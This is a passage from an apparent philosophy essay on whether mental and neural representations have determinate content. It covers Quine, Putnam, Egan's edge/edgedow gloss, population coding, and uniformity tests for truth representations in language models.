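Philosophers of language have found similar ties in what words refer to. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" and "stage in the life of a rabbit" fit the same occasions, because none of these things is ever present without the others. Pointing twice and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the translation, because the linguist first has to translate "the same as". If she translates it as "part of the same animal as", the answers will fit rabbit parts too. Egan includes "fly stage" and "undetached fly part" among the candidates for the content of the frog's visual state.

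Quine also gave a general method for producing rival interpretations. Let *π* be a function that pairs every object with an object, one to one. We reinterpret each name so that it refers to *π*(*a*) instead of *a*, and each predicate so that it applies to *π*(*x*) whenever it used to apply to *x*. Then

*a* is *F* if and only if *π*(*a*) is one of the things *π*(*x*) for which *x* is *F*,

so every sentence keeps its truth value. The swap between Billy and the Taj Mahal works in this way.

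Putnam strengthened the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) by preserving the truth value of each sentence in every possible situation, as well as in the actual one. His example was "A cat is on a mat", with "cat" and "mat" reinterpreted as follows:

| Situation | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | The sentence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
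| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

The natural objection is that cats cause us to use the word "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam replied that we could reinterpret the word "cause" too. Lewis answered that a causal theory requires a word's referent to actually cause its use, however anyone interprets the word "cause". His answer is convincing for internal states, since an experimenter can change what a rat sees and record the effect on its neurons without first settling what "cause" refers to.

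The tests also exclude Putnam's reading of "cat" more easily than Quine's alternatives. Putnam's reading is gerrymandered because it changes from one situation to the next only to give the right result. "Undetached fly part" applies to every case by one rule, and anyone who removes the fly removes its parts too. Naturalness might favour whole flies, but only if we can justify our measure of naturalness.

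### Facts about the system

Realists about content hold that the tests track facts about the system, and they can accept that these facts sometimes fit several mappings. On Shea's theory, the facts are the correlations and structural correspondences that explain how the system performs its tasks. In a reply to reviewers, Shea lists Egan's objections that his theory has a pragmatic element he hasn't recognised and that it leaves contents with nothing to explain.

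The second objection is more serious. We can explain why frogs survive by saying that certain cells fire when nutritious things fly past and make the frog snap at them. It is not obvious what we add by saying that the cells *represent* nutritious things. A realist can reply that we add nothing further, because attributing the content is picking out the correlation that explains the frog's success. The pragmatic element is that we choose which behaviour to explain, but this doesn't let us choose which correlations explain it.

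### Egan's gloss

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. *Mathematical content* is part of the scientific theory. In David Marr's theory of vision, for instance, one mechanism takes in the light intensity at points in an image and computes a smoothing function, which helps later stages find sharp changes in intensity. The mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of an auditory system. *Cognitive content*, such as "edge of an object", belongs to a *gloss*, an informal commentary that connects the mathematics with the ability the theorist wants to explain.

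Egan illustrates the gloss with an imaginary mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps animals there see what is around them. The author of a textbook for Earth writes that the states represent edges. When the publisher asks for one edition that will sell on both planets, the author writes instead that they represent "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. The new content is as scientifically respectable as the old, but readers dislike the book because they need an appendix to translate edgedows back into edges. For Egan, the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on the audience and its questions.

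Egan still requires a content to fit the way the device uses its states to perform the task, which is enough to rule out share prices. On her view, the tests limit which glosses are reasonable but do not identify a single correct one.

According to the BSPS review of Egan's book, realists ask why a mapping successfully captures a system's causal organisation and predicts its behaviour. They answer that the system really does compute with vehicles that have content. Egan can answer that her theory already explains this success without cognitive content, because it includes facts about the environment as well as the mathematics. For example, sharp changes in intensity that coincide at several scales usually mark something physical, such as the boundary of an object. The word "edge" makes this explanation easier to follow.

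Mace and Roskies make a different point in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, that Egan's realism about vehicles fits uneasily with her pragmatism about content. One reason to agree is that neuroscientists often decide which firing patterns to group together by asking what the patterns stand for. A defender of Egan could reply that the grouping is correct only if the rest of the system responds to those patterns in the same way, regardless of how the researcher arrived at it.

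Terence Horgan and George Graham suggest that consciousness could determine which mapping is correct. They hold that conscious states have definite contents, and that only one assignment of contents to all our other states would fit coherently with these. Egan replies that scientists don't assign contents in this way. Gallistel concluded that the Tunisian desert ant represents its own position by studying how it forages and the errors it makes. Whether ants are conscious played no part in his theory.

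### Two contents in one population

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that the contents neuroscientists assign depend partly on the neuroscientists. They start from the fact that a group of neurons can carry information about several things at once. If the activity of two neurons always satisfies *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> = *X* and *n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> = *Y*, the pair reveals both quantities, although neither neuron alone reveals either. Hacohen and Vishne find the same arrangement in Mante's experiment with coloured moving dots. Most of the recorded neurons responded to a mixture of variables, while the population carried colour and motion along roughly perpendicular directions.

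They then argue that representation is exclusive, so whatever represents *X* represents only *X*. If dots are green and moving left, a state with the content "red" is wrong, while a state with the content "red or moving left" is right, so no state can have both contents. One population can therefore represent both colour and motion only relative to different things, such as different biological functions. They compare this to someone who is legally married to different people in two countries. They argue that both functions exist in nature, and that only a researcher can single one out, by focusing on it.

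A naturalist could object that if two processes of natural selection gave the population two functions, each function would fix its own content without a researcher's help. Hacohen and Vishne reply that there are still two processes, and that considering one without the other is a choice. This reply is weak because a fact can be relative to something without depending on anyone's attention. In their own comparison, each marriage is valid under its country's law whether or not anyone is thinking about that country.

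The naturalist could also choose different vehicles. If the sum *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> is one vehicle and the difference *n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> is another, each has a single content. Researchers who study language models already treat directions as vehicles. Hacohen and Vishne insist that the vehicle is the whole population because no single neuron tracks either quantity, but that reason doesn't rule out a sum of two neurons' activity. Their conclusion is also limited to representations in the neuroscientists' sense, and they do not deny that thoughts have contents independent of any observer.

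### Uniformity as a pragmatic requirement

Herrmann and Levinstein give a pragmatic reason for the uniformity test. They require a language model's representation of truth to be uniform because uniformity makes it useful to the people studying the model. If a model represented truth so irregularly that nobody could predict where to look for whether it classed a new sentence as true, they would see little use in saying that it represents truth at all.

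The same model could pass later if researchers found better methods. Herrmann and Levinstein mention *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These tools might show that a scheme follows a rule even though it looked irregular with a simple probe.

One objection is that the requirement for a decoding method to work across a wide range of domains gets weaker as the tools improve. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that the requirement stays the same, and that better tools change which kinds of representation people can show to meet it. If so, a failed test is weak evidence about the model, as with an encrypted computation whose key nobody has. A passed test is better evidence, because a decoding rule cannot keep working on new subjects unless the model has some regularity for it to rely on.

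Another objection is that many theories of belief don't require any particular internal representation, let alone a uniform one. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, but say their requirements are meant for language models. They say a model's behaviour provides limited evidence of belief, while anyone with access can inspect its activations in full.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain why it matters whether language models have beliefs and desires. According to some theories of moral status, a being can be harmed when its desires go unsatisfied, and many warnings about AI safety are based on the assumption that AI systems will have goals of their own.
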